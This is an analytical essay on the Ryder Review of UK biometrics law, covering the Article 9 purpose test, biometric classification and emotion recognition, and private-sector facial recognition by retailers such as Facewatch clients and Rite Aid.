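# The Ryder Review on biometric classification, emotion recognition and private-sector use

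## The Ryder Review and the law it examined

In *The Ryder Review* (2022), Matthew Ryder assessed the law on biometric data in England and Wales and recommended ten changes to it. Biometric data is, roughly, information that software extracts from a person's body or behaviour and that can single that person out, such as a fingerprint record, a voiceprint or a set of facial measurements. Most of the Review concerns police forces, which were the best-known users of biometric data at the time. Ryder also looked more briefly at organisations that use the data to sort people or draw conclusions about them, and at private companies, such as shops and employers, that use it for any purpose.

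Ryder is a barrister at Matrix Chambers in London who works on human rights, policing, surveillance and data law. He was a Deputy Mayor of London from 2016 to 2018. He was Queen's Counsel (QC) when the Review came out and has been King's Counsel (KC) since the change of monarch in September 2022.

### Origin and method

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, commissioned the Review in January 2020. The main prompt was live facial recognition (LFR), in which software compares faces captured on camera, in real time, with a watchlist of people the operator is looking for. The Metropolitan Police had used LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and South Wales Police had piloted it in 2017 and 2018. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for an independent review of how biometric data may be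 used and kept. When the government had not responded after six months, the Institute commissioned a review itself.

Ryder feared that newer biometric technologies would develop faster than the law, as police use of DNA had. In 2001 Parliament let the police keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely, after a case in which a sample they had kept unlawfully led to a conviction for rape. Within a few years the UK had the largest DNA database in the world. It held records of children and of people who had never been charged, and young Black men were over-represented on it. Parliament did not restrict the practice until the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, four years after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK in *S and Marper*.

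The brief covered the public and private sectors, and the Institute planned to publish in October 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*. The pandemic delayed the work, and the Review came out on 29 June 2022.

Ryder's team consisted of another barrister, a pupil barrister (one still in training) and a consultant on data ethics. They read policy reports, case law and social science on the effects of algorithms. They also read the technical literature, though none of them was a computer scientist. A seven-member advisory board, with expertise ranging from clinical genetics to internet law and criminology, suggested contacts and questioned the team's thinking. The team also interviewed 24 people between September 2020 and February 2021, individually or in small groups, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

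The witnesses who agreed to go on the record included police officers, regulators, two government ministers, academics, equality lawyers and campaigners from the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch. No retailer, employer or technology company appears on the list. Ryder had meant to treat public and private uses equally, but companies engaged less and the witnesses knew less about them, so the Review ended up mainly about public bodies. One of its most quoted findings is that no witness thought the existing law fit for purpose. This is strong evidence about policing, because police officers and campaigners agreed on it, but much weaker evidence about shops and workplaces, which few of the witnesses had studied.

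### Identification, classification and emotion recognition

Identification means using biometric data to establish or confirm who someone is. A school does this when it scans pupils' faces at the lunch till to charge the right account. The BBC's *New biometrics laws urgently needed, review finds* repeats this example, one of several from the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Classification means using biometric data to sort people by a trait, a state or a predicted behaviour. For example, a shop camera might count how many men and how many women come in. The software has to examine each face, but it doesn't have to identify the person. Ryder also calls this "categorisation" and "profiling", without firmly distinguishing the three terms.

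Emotion recognition is a form of classification in which software infers feelings or intentions from the face, the voice or other bodily signals. Another example the BBC repeated is an AI system that scores video interviews with job candidates for "enthusiasm". It also scores them for "conscientiousness and responsibility", which are traits rather than feelings, and this is one reason to treat emotion recognition and other kinds of classification together. The phrase "emotion recognition" appears in the main text of the Review only in a description of the EU's draft AI law, although some of Ryder's examples of classification amount to emotion recognition.

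A single camera can serve all of these purposes, and an operator can switch between them by changing the software. Under UK law, switching can change which rules apply.

### What counts as biometric data

The central statute is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the version of the EU's data protection law that the UK kept after Brexit. Its formal title is therefore still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it.

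Ryder divides the UK GDPR's definition of biometric data into three elements: source, method and capacity. The source element requires the data to relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so the way someone walks or types can qualify, as can their face. The method element requires the data to result from "specific technical processing". An ordinary photograph of a customer is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when software measures the face and produces a template, a numerical description that a computer can compare with others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator at the time, regarded the method element as the operative part of the definition. The capacity element requires the data to "allow or confirm" the unique identification of the person.

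Ryder settled on data that can identify a person with some confidence, not necessarily with certainty. The Forensic Science Regulator had told Ryder's team that no biometric identifies anyone absolutely. The High Court had also taken a practical approach in *Bridges*, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, where it referred to identification "with some accuracy".

The definition does not depend on what an organisation does with the data. The ICO's *Biometric data guidance* likewise states that information is biometric because of its qualities, regardless of its use. A template that a shop uses only to guess a customer's sex is therefore still biometric data, provided it is detailed enough to identify that customer.

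### The purpose test in Article 9

Article 9 of the UK GDPR lists the kinds of personal data that the law treats as most sensitive, known as special category data. They include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. An organisation may process this data only if one of ten conditions applies, such as the person's explicit consent, a need arising under employment law, or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

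Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when an organisation processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". For example, a shop's software might make a template of every customer's face. The shop needs an Article 9 condition if it compares the templates with a watchlist of suspected thieves, because its purpose is then to identify people. On the plain meaning of the words, it doesn't need one if it uses the same templates only to estimate customers' ages.

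The second shop must still have a lawful basis for handling the data, tell people about it, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure, as with any personal data. Some classification also falls under Article 9 because of what it reveals. Software that sorts customers by ethnic origin, for example, produces data revealing ethnic origin, which is special category data in its own right. Article 9 does not list age, sex or suitability for a job. Job suitability was the example that troubled Ryder when he argued that the purpose test leaves a gap.

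Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the phrase. On a broad reading, it covers every case in which software generates a template to compare one person with others. Ryder preferred the natural meaning, in which "purpose" is the organisation's reason for processing the data, as it is elsewhere in the UK GDPR. He added that even the broad reading would miss some methods of classification, so his argument for changing the law does not depend on which reading is correct.

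EU negotiators added the qualification late, in 2016, during the closed talks that settled the final text. Ryder reports that no official record of their reasons exists. According to the High Court's judgment in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the Information Commissioner explained that the drafters apparently wanted to limit when biometric data would count as special category data. If so, the narrow scope was deliberate, and anyone who wants to widen it has to argue that the drafters chose wrongly.

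The *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) has since changed other parts of Article 9 of the UK GDPR, but as of 8 August 2026 the wording of Article 9(1) on biometric data had not changed. Section 74 of the Act inserts a new Article 11A, which lets the Secretary of State add further kinds of processing to the Article 9 ban by regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A minister could use that power to bring biometric classification under Article 9 more quickly than by passing a new Act.

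The regulator is now the Information Commission, which took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A board now makes the decisions that the law used to assign to a single commissioner, but the regulator's role and powers are the same.

### Which laws bind private companies

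England and Wales had no single statute on biometrics when Ryder wrote. He called the existing rules a patchwork of data protection, human rights, equality and criminal justice law. Only some of these laws apply to private companies.

Data protection law applies to a supermarket as it does to a council. The regulator can demand information from either, order it to change what it is doing, and fine it.

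The Equality Act 2010 applies to companies as well. Employers and businesses that serve the public may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. This includes indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. If an employer makes all staff clock in by face, and the scanner fails more often on darker skin so that Black employees lose pay, the employer may be breaking the law without meaning to. Ryder slightly overstates this when he writes that a neutral practice with such an effect "will be unlawful", because the Act gives the employer a defence if the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

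Human rights law mostly does not bind companies. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, public authorities must respect the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An authority that interferes with that right has to show that clear law governs what it did and that the interference was proportionate. In *Bridges* the courts held that capturing a face for even a moment engages Article 8, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the legal framework was inadequate. Shoppers generally cannot bring that claim against a private store that scans them with the same technology. Ryder called this a potential lacuna, but noted that judges can narrow it by developing the law between private parties in line with human rights.

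The public sector equality duty, a separate part of the Equality Act, does not bind ordinary companies either. Public authorities must have "due regard" to equality whenever they make decisions, and they cannot hand the task to a supplier. The duty can still affect companies that sell to the state. After *Bridges*, a police force cannot simply accept a vendor's assurance that its software is unbiased, although a shop buying the same product has no equivalent duty to question it. Megan Goulding of Liberty told the Review that vendors might have to disclose more about their training data as a result of *Bridges*.

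The Home Office issues the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice under the Protection of Freedoms Act. Police forces and local authorities must have regard to the Code, but it is voluntary for private companies. The commissioner responsible for it could encourage companies to follow it but had no power to inspect them or enforce it. The 2022 edition also offers little guidance on biometrics, which it mentions only twice.

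Schools are an exception to these general rules, because the Protection of Freedoms Act has a specific rule for them. A school must tell a child's parents and get consent from at least one of them before it processes the child's biometric information. If the child refuses, the school must stop, even if the parents have consented, and offer another way to do things such as pay for lunch. No comparable statute gives employees or shoppers a right to an alternative.

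The Ryder Review recommended (1) passing a new, technologically neutral statute on biometrics; (2) covering classification as well as identification; (3) writing codes of practice for particular sectors or technologies; (4) writing a legally binding code for live facial recognition (LFR); (5) suspending LFR in public until the statute and that code exist; (6) keeping existing human rights, equality and data protection duties; (7) creating a national Biometrics Ethics Board to advise on public-sector uses; (8) publishing the board's advice; (9) simplifying oversight and funding it better; and (10) doing further work on private-sector use. Recommendations 1 to 5 and 10 matter most for classification and for private companies.

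## Why the Review wanted classification regulated as strictly as identification

Ryder's second recommendation is that the new biometrics statute should cover classification as well as identification. He starts from the gap in Article 9, which may not cover a template that a shop uses only to sort its customers. The template could still identify those customers, and a thief who copied the shop's files could use them to look for particular people.

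Classification can also harm a person as much as identification can. A job candidate whom hiring software scores poorly can be rejected even if the software never identifies them. The Ryder Review concluded that organisations should have to apply comparable safeguards to both uses.

Ryder is less clear about how closely the safeguards for classification should match those for identification. In the body of the Review, he asks at different points for "equivalent", "similar" and "equal" safeguards, but in Recommendation 2 he asks only for "appropriate" ones. A government could adopt the recommendation as worded and still write lighter rules for classification.

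### The regulator's reading of Article 9

When Ryder was writing, the ICO read Article 9 much more broadly than its wording suggests. In its general guidance, it told organisations to comply with the Article if they used biometrics to learn something about a person, make a decision about them or treat them differently in any way. That covers hiring software and almost every other kind of classification. Ryder called this a helpful attempt to clarify the law but thought it open to challenge, because the Article refers to unique identification. Guidance cannot change a statute, so a company that disagreed with the ICO could ask a court to follow the Article's wording.

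The ICO later took the narrower reading, which justified Ryder's doubts about the wider one. It had already written in a formal opinion, *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), that classifying faces usually involves biometric data but only "potentially" special category data. In its February 2024 guidance, it set out more firmly that biometric data becomes special category data only if an organisation uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone uniquely. Ethnic origin and health are still covered separately, but only if the organisation means to infer them.

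Ryder was concerned with data that gets weaker protection under data protection law. He did not discuss techniques that may fall outside that law altogether, which the ICO warned about in *Biometrics* (2022), four months after the Review. The ICO's examples included software that draws conclusions about people from fleeting facial expressions, typing patterns or physiological signals. The output of such software "may or may not be personal data", depending on whether and how someone links it to a known person.

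The ICO promised separate guidance on classification by the end of 2024, but its *About this guidance* still excluded the subject in July 2026. The ICO's 2025 strategy named emotion inference as an emerging risk, according to Biometric Update's *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO*, but its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reported no work on it. Guidance could only have explained the existing rules anyway. When organisations commented on the draft of the 2024 guidance, the ICO replied that any change to their legal obligations was a matter for Parliament.

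In the *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, asked for more specific law on police use of technology that infers people's emotions or actions, because of the "significant risk of unwarranted outcomes". This supports Ryder's view that general data protection law is not enough. But the ICO did not ask for the same law to cover companies, and said that any extension beyond law enforcement needed more analysis and debate.

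### The comparison with metadata

Ryder expected lawmakers to assume that classification needs much less protection than identification because identification is potentially more intrusive. He compared this to an earlier mistake about communications metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Lawmakers had thought metadata needed far less protection than the messages themselves because reading a message is potentially more intrusive, and Ryder cites the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 as an example. But metadata can reveal a great deal. Someone who sees that a person rang a cancer clinic six times in a week can guess a lot about that person's health without hearing the calls.

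The comparison is a good argument against leaving classification almost unregulated, but it gives less support for equal safeguards. Classification could need strong safeguards without needing ones as strict as those for identification.

### Job scoring, lie detection and ethnic profiling

Ryder illustrates the harm with three systems, one of which concerns job candidates. His source for it is *In re HireVue*, a 2019 case that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, brought before the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue sells software for video interviews. Ryder names the company only in a footnote and does not describe how its product worked, but the example fits his argument because an employer already knows who its candidates are and has no need to identify them from their faces.

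Ryder's second example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border control project that tried to detect lying from travellers' faces by looking for what its developers called "biomarkers of deceit". It is the Review's clearest case of emotion recognition, if the term includes inferring intentions. A false result could seriously affect a traveller, but Ryder gives no error rates for the system.

The third is Origins, software that several UK police forces used to find out whether particular ethnic groups specialise in particular types of crime. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had raised concerns about it. Ryder uses it to show that sorting people by characteristics such as race can lead to discrimination. He adds, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, that the categories in such tools may be contested or flawed. But he does not say what data Origins uses, so readers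 cannot tell whether it uses biometrics. The law also already gives extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin, so Origins is a poor illustration of the gap in Article 9.

Ryder also mentions software that might determine a person's health before travel or their eligibility for a service. In each case he describes possible harm but offers no evidence of how many people have suffered it.

None of Ryder's ten recommendations mentions emotion recognition, so they cover it only as a form of classification. A lie detector at a border and a camera that counts men and women would therefore come under the same general statute, and only a code of practice could set stricter rules for the lie detector.

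### What organisations would have to do first

Recommendation 1 would require public bodies and private companies to complete several checks before testing, piloting or using biometric technology on members of the public.

An organisation would first have to assess how the system might affect people of different races, sexes, ages and so on, and publish the result. Ryder modelled this requirement on the public sector equality duty, so it would be new for most companies. The organisation would also have to publish a privacy assessment covering groups as well as individuals. Ryder included groups because he accepted a criticism from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, that data protection law focuses on harm to individuals and deals poorly with discrimination and profiling.

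Next, the organisation would have to assess how accurately the particular software performs. It would also have to show that using the system is necessary for a legitimate aim, that no less intrusive method would do, and that the benefits fairly balance the effects on people's rights. The Ryder Review does not explicitly require it to publish either analysis. A public body would also have to refer its plans to the new Biometrics Ethics Board.

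Ryder also wanted organisations to get authorisation from a statutory body, or at least consult one, before using a new technology or an existing one in a new way. Two equality lawyers, Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters, had told him that the present law lets people sue after a breach but does too little to prevent one. The checks are meant to help prevent breaches, but they are mostly procedural. Ryder does not propose a minimum level of accuracy, for example, and suggests that codes of practice could set such thresholds.

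### An invented example: the advertising screen

Suppose a company installs an advertising screen in a shopping centre. When someone stops to look, a camera captures their face and software turns the image into a template. The software estimates the person's age, sex and mood, picks an advert to match, and deletes the template within a second.

The example is invented, but parts of it are realistic. By 2021 the ICO knew of proposals for billboards that would estimate the age, sex and ethnicity of passers-by, and it had reviewed one company's risk assessment for facial recognition in advertising. The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, says in its article *Live facial recognition* that such systems are still not commonplace.

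Data protection law applies to the screen as soon as the camera captures a recognisable face, even if the template is deleted quickly. If the template is detailed enough to identify the person, it is also biometric data. But under the ICO's 2024 interpretation, the company does not need an Article 9 condition, because it is not trying to identify anyone or to find signs of ethnicity or illness.

The company still needs an ordinary lawful basis for the screen. Consent would be difficult, since the ICO does not accept that people consent by walking into a building. The company would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", and would then have to show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the processing is necessary for that purpose, and that shoppers' rights do not outweigh its interests. Necessity might be the hardest to show. The ICO's opinion is that an organisation should not use live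 facial recognition just because it saves money or is part of a business model, and the company could choose adverts by time of day instead. The existing law may therefore be enough to stop the screen, if the regulator investigates.

The company would be in a worse position if the ICO's earlier, wider reading of Article 9 were correct, because it could not realistically get explicit consent from everyone who stopped. The main alternative, "substantial public interest", covers purposes such as preventing crime and protecting children, and advertising would be very hard to fit under it. The company would probably have to redesign the screen so that people opted in.

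Ryder's duties would instead require the company to find out whether its estimates were less reliable for some groups, such as people with darker skin or facial paralysis, and to publish what it found. It would also have to publish a privacy assessment, test the software's accuracy and justify using a camera at all. It might have to consult a statutory body, since reading shoppers' moods is a new use of the technology. It would not have to go to the ethics board, although a council that ran the same screen would. If the company completed these steps satisfactorily and complied with data protection law, it could switch the screen on.

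Ryder's proposal is in one respect milder than extending Article 9 to classification, which would prohibit the screen unless the company met a listed condition. The proposal's main advantages are timing and publicity. Data protection law already requires companies to assess high-risk uses in advance, but they don't have to publish the assessment, and shoppers may never learn enough to complain.

### Whether the safeguards should be equal

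Ryder is not entirely consistent about whether identification is more intrusive than classification. Early in the Review he writes that identification is "not necessarily more rights-intrusive" than classification, but later he calls identification potentially the most intrusive use of biometrics. Both statements can be true if identification is more intrusive in the worst cases but not in many ordinary ones. But then equal safeguards do not obviously follow, because the law might need to be strictest on the most dangerous kinds of identification.

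A better defence of his position is that the distinction between identification and classification is a poor guide to harm. Unlocking a phone with your face is identification and poses little risk to anyone, while an employer that rejects candidates because of their expressions is using classification. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute made a similar point when she recommended to Ryder's team that biometrics be regulated according to risk. She described live facial recognition as the most harmful current use of biometrics and one-to-one matching, such as phone unlocking, as the least harmful, although both are forms of identification. Her argument supports bringing classification into the statute, but it also suggests that the duties should vary with the use, which Ryder leaves largely to the codes of practice.

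Ryder had little evidence to settle the question. Few of his witnesses had thought about classification, but those who had considered it agreed that it could be seriously intrusive and needed careful regulation. Because he had so little evidence, he declined to adopt the European data protection authorities' call to ban some kinds of classification. He also overstated his support. He listed the European Commission among the bodies whose views were consistent with his own, but two chapters later he criticised the Commission's draft AI law for regulating classification less strictly than identification.

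### Signals that cannot identify anyone

Ryder kept the UK GDPR's definition of biometric data, which requires that the data can identify someone. This gives the statute a clear boundary and keeps it in line with existing law, but it leaves out some emotion recognition. A sensor that estimates stress from skin moisture may record too little to identify the person. The company with the advertising screen might escape the new duties by replacing its camera with one too coarse to identify shoppers but good enough to detect a smile.

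Later work has questioned this choice. *The Data Brief*, a newsletter from the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers, summarises a report on biometrics and law enforcement that calls a focus on unique identification outdated. The report recommends a broader definition that includes age estimation, emotion recognition and sorting by demographic group. Ryder partly foresaw the problem. He wrote that the statute should not rule out further regulation of other kinds of processing that intruded on privacy in similar ways. But if the harm comes from an employer's or border guard's judgement of a person, it is hard to see why protection should depend on whether the underlying data could also have identified them.

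### Accuracy and what it measures

The Review reports one well-known study of classification, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, although Ryder does not use it to support Recommendation 2. The study tested commercial software that classified faces by sex. Ryder reports that the software misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not test identification, although people often cite it as evidence that facial recognition misidentifies Black women. The products it tested are now many years old, so the figures are weak evidence about the error rates of current software. But they show that companies sold classification software with very large differences in accuracy between groups, which an equality assessment of the kind Ryder proposed should have found.

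Researchers can check software's classification of sex relatively easily by comparing its answer with a record, but emotions are harder to check. The ICO described the science behind emotion detection as "highly contested", and recent studies show why.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared software's readings of users' faces with the emotions the users reported. The two matched 23.8% of the time, even after the researchers left out emotions the software was not built to detect. Random guessing would have scored 16.7%. The sample was only about 40 recorded expressions, so the software may have done no better than chance. Disgust and anger made up 62.5% of the expressions the software recorded, while the users mostly reported being happy, calm or attentive. This skew towards negative emotions may come partly from training data. According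 to *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026), people who label photographs for such systems are more likely to see anger than happiness in ambiguous or low-quality images.

Better training data would not solve the whole problem, because a face does not always show what a person feels. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) examined people's faces during the most critical event in its trials, when a pedestrian crossed in front of a vehicle with a dynamic driving style. For 15 of the 24 people in the analysis, the software classified the face as neutral throughout. The researchers checked the recordings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. They had also excluded some participants because the software could not read their expressions reliably, and skin tone was one of the causes.

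Some evidence from job interviews points the other way. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that software did much better than human interviewers at telling from facial expressions and head movements whether applicants were promoting themselves or being deceptive. This result deserves some weight, since employers will go on judging candidates with or without software. But outperforming interviewers does not make software accurate enough to reject people. The study also treated applicants' own questionnaire answers as the truth about whether they had been deceptive. The researchers checked the reliability of those answers against personality scores that other software had inferred from the applicants' faces, which assumes part of what they were trying to prove.

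These results expose a problem with Ryder's accuracy assessment, which does not specify whether an organisation must test how well its software recognises expressions or how well it recognises feelings. Software can be accurate about an expression and wrong about the feeling behind it, as in the driving study. The company with the advertising screen could truthfully report that its software recognises 95% of smiles. The screen could then pass its assessment without anyone checking whether it can tell a shopper's mood, unless the statute or a code of practice required a comparison with what people felt.

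## What the Review said about shops and workplaces

Ryder did not think he could propose detailed rules for companies. He cited the companies' limited engagement, his witnesses' limited knowledge, and the fact that researchers had written less about private uses of biometrics than about public ones. He warned readers not to infer that police uses matter most, quoting the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which saw as much potential for "nefarious use" in the private sector as in the public.

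### What Ryder proposed and what he left for later

Ryder still made three firm proposals about companies. The new statute should bind them and give them duties similar to those of public bodies. The binding code on live facial recognition (LFR) should cover private users and the sharing of data between companies and the police. The suspension of LFR should apply to companies as well as the police.

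Ryder wanted codes to have the same force as in Scotland, where the police must comply with the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's code. Breaking that code does not in itself make anyone liable, but the commissioner can issue a compliance notice, and ignoring the notice is contempt of court. These notices would matter more for shops than for the police, because people could also seek judicial review if a police force broke the code, but generally not if a company did.

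Ryder included companies partly to stop the police from avoiding their own rules. If companies work to looser standards, a police force can benefit by using a company's data or software. He gives the example of Clearview AI, an American company that copied more than three billion images from websites and built a face search engine used by over 600 law enforcement agencies and other organisations. He adopted three conditions from the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from public–private collaboration* (2021), which dealt with places such as shops and shopping centres. Anyone planning a collaboration would have to show that it is necessary and that the data sharing is proportionate, and specify exactly what types of data the partners will share.

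The argument for suspending live facial recognition (LFR) is weaker for shops than for the police. Ryder relied on the range of organisations calling for a ban and on the *Bridges* judgment. But *Bridges* was decided largely on human rights law, which mostly does not bind companies, so it does not show that a shop's use of LFR is unlawful. He wanted even trials to stop, because the deployments in *Bridges* had been trials. He did not support the permanent ban that Liberty and Big Brother Watch wanted, because he could not rule out that LFR could be used in a way that respects people's rights under a proper legal framework.

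The suspension would also have covered only LFR, which is a form of identification. A supermarket would have had to switch off its watchlist, but it could have kept using the same cameras to guess customers' ages or moods. An employer could have kept scoring video interviews. Ryder explained that he singled out LFR because it was more widely used and dominated the evidence, and said that many other biometric technologies pose similar risks. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it left classification out of his most drastic proposal.

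Recommendation 10 left the remaining questions to further research on the specific safeguards companies need. Ryder singled out biometrics at work and collaboration between companies and public bodies for study, but did not say who should do the research or by when. When the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework in December 2025, it asked only about law enforcement, a limit William Page criticises in *Two cameras, two rules*.

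### Cases from shops and private estates

Most of the cases Ryder cites come from the press. News reports are good evidence that a company used a system but weaker evidence of how well it worked, because the company usually holds the performance figures.

The best-known case is King's Cross, a large private estate in London. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that its managers had been using facial recognition for two years to track thousands of people. After initial denials, it emerged that the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police had given the company databases of people the police were interested in. The managers said that the system helped the police fight crime and that they had deleted all the data. The ICO opened an investigation in August 2019 but had published no findings by the time of the Review. The case is good evidence that police forces and a landlord could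 share watchlist data without the public knowing, which supports having a code on collaboration. It does not show whether the system caught any offenders or flagged the wrong people.

The Ryder Review also mentions partnerships between police and private operators at the Meadowhall shopping centre in Sheffield and the Trafford Centre in Manchester. The Trafford Centre system made one positive match from 15 million samples. This suggests that the operators scanned a great many faces for very little result, which is relevant to whether the scanning was proportionate. But the figure doesn't show how accurate the system was without a count of how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras. The system could have missed dozens of them, or there could have been only one to find.

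The main British retail case is the use of LFR in 18 Co-op shops to reduce theft and abuse of staff. The chain was Southern Co-op, as Fortune (2022) reported when Big Brother Watch complained about it to the ICO. Its supplier, Facewatch, builds watchlists from the people its clients report. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog article that draws on the complaint, staff could report incidents from the previous two years without first going to the police, and Facewatch then shared the person's details with subscribing shops within eight miles in London or 46 miles in very rural areas.

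Ryder objected to the "lack of any safeguards" over private watchlists, which he thought created a risk of discrimination. He overstated the lack of safeguards, because data protection law applied. According to Local Government Lawyer's summary of its 2021 opinion, the ICO told organisations to consult it if their risk assessments found risks they could not reduce. But no rule specifically covered who could be put on a shop's watchlist or how strong the evidence had to be.

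The Review's American example is Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that installed facial recognition in hundreds of stores over eight years, mostly in poorer, non-white areas. It stopped in 2020 after a Reuters investigation. The locations show that the company watched some communities more than others, but not that its software made more mistakes about them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that it did. In a complaint that Rite Aid settled in December 2023, the FTC said the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. The software sometimes matched customers with people whom staff at stores thousands of miles away had added to the database. Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. Rite Aid had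 not tested the software's accuracy before using it, or asked its suppliers whether anyone else had.

Because Rite Aid settled, no court tested these allegations. The company agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. It paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that this was because a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the regulator's main ways of obtaining money. The case is the best support for Ryder's view that companies should have to assess a system's accuracy before they use it. A basic test might have exposed the false matches in 2012, but the regulator did not act until three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology.

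### British shops since the Review

The government did not impose the suspension, and facial recognition has spread to the largest supermarket chains. In 2025 Asda began a trial of live facial recognition in five shops in Greater Manchester, according to Biometric Update's *Asda supermarket chain faces legal complaint over facial recognition*. Asda said it had recorded about 1,400 assaults on its staff the year before. Sainsbury's is extending Facewatch from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026, SmarterArticles reports.

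In November 2026, Big Brother Watch's summary of a *Daily Mail* report (2026) said that Tesco would adopt facial recognition across 3,000 stores. Tesco's system is retrospective, meaning that software searches images after the event rather than live. Ryder's suspension would therefore not have stopped it, although his statute would have covered it.

Sainsbury's says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its early results, and that more than nine in ten offenders did not return (Biometric Update, January 2026). If these figures are right, staff benefit considerably. But they are the company's own, and a fall in one shop does not show that crime fell overall, because thieves may have gone to a shop without cameras. The figures also do not show that extra guards would have achieved less, which is the comparison Ryder's necessity test would require.

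Facewatch claims that its system is 99.98% accurate and that someone reviews every alert before staff act on it, according to Biometric Update. The accuracy figure means little unless the company explains what it is a percentage of. If 99.98% of alerts are correct, one in 5,000 is wrong. If the figure covers every face scanned, a supermarket with 10,000 customers a day would get about two false alerts daily. SmarterArticles points out that no independent auditor produced the figure and that Facewatch decides which matches were correct.

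Even a correct match can lead staff to accuse an innocent person. In April 2025 an employee at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. The system had recognised him correctly, but someone had wrongly reported him for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit, when he had bought cat treats for £7, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*. Facewatch suspended the user who had entered the report.

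Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London removed Warren Rajah after confusing him with someone the system had listed as an offender. Sainsbury's blamed human error, not the technology, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*. Rajah then had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to establish that he was not on its watchlist, according to SmarterArticles.

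Assessing the software's accuracy would probably not have prevented either incident. A rule on what evidence a shop must have before adding someone to a watchlist would have helped Long, and better checks by the staff who received the alert would have helped Rajah. The incidents show that Ryder was right to be concerned about watchlists, but he left these safeguards to a code of practice for others to write.

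Nobody knows how common such cases are. Over the previous year, Big Brother Watch had been in contact with 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged, according to its summary of a *Guardian* report (2026). That number covers only people who found a campaign group, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Others may never have learned why staff were watching them. A former security guard cited in the same report said that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* adds that the Home Office has acknowledged that facial recognition cameras misidentify Black and Asian people more often than white people, and women more often than men.

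### The ICO's findings on Facewatch

The ICO had examined Facewatch before most of this expansion. In February 2022, it told the company that Facewatch was breaking data protection law, according to the letter that closed the case (ICO, 2023). The breaches concerned fairness and transparency, how long Facewatch kept data, its legal basis for using biometric and criminal offence data, and children's rights, among other things. The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest, but found that Facewatch had not balanced it properly against people's rights.

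The ICO took no enforcement action, because Facewatch had made changes and promised more. According to Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the company would concentrate on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, keep vulnerable people off its watchlists, and appoint a data protection officer. Bonner later added that the decision was "not a blanket approval of Facewatch, nor of LFR use".

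The investigation shows that existing law could change how a private watchlist worked, despite Ryder's phrase about a lack of any safeguards. It also shows the weakness of relying on correcting breaches afterwards. Facewatch was already running a national watchlist when the ICO found the breaches, and the case took another 13 months to close. The ICO warned that it would look again if anyone reported further incidents. Shipton reports that by February 2026 the ICO was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about Long's case. Yet the facial recognition work in the ICO's March 2026 strategy update consisted of audits, research and advice on police use, with nothing on shops.

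Facewatch is starting to work more closely with the police. It planned to alert them about four seconds after a flagged person entered a shop, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 Facewatch also began testing a service that compiles shops' incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for police forces, but would not say which forces accept them. A shop worker's suspicion can now bring a police response before any officer has looked into it, whereas at King's Cross the police passed their suspicions to a company. Ryder wanted a binding code to control this kind of collaboration, and Facewatch's refusal to name the forces would be hard to reconcile with the openness he wanted.

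### Monitoring and recruitment at work

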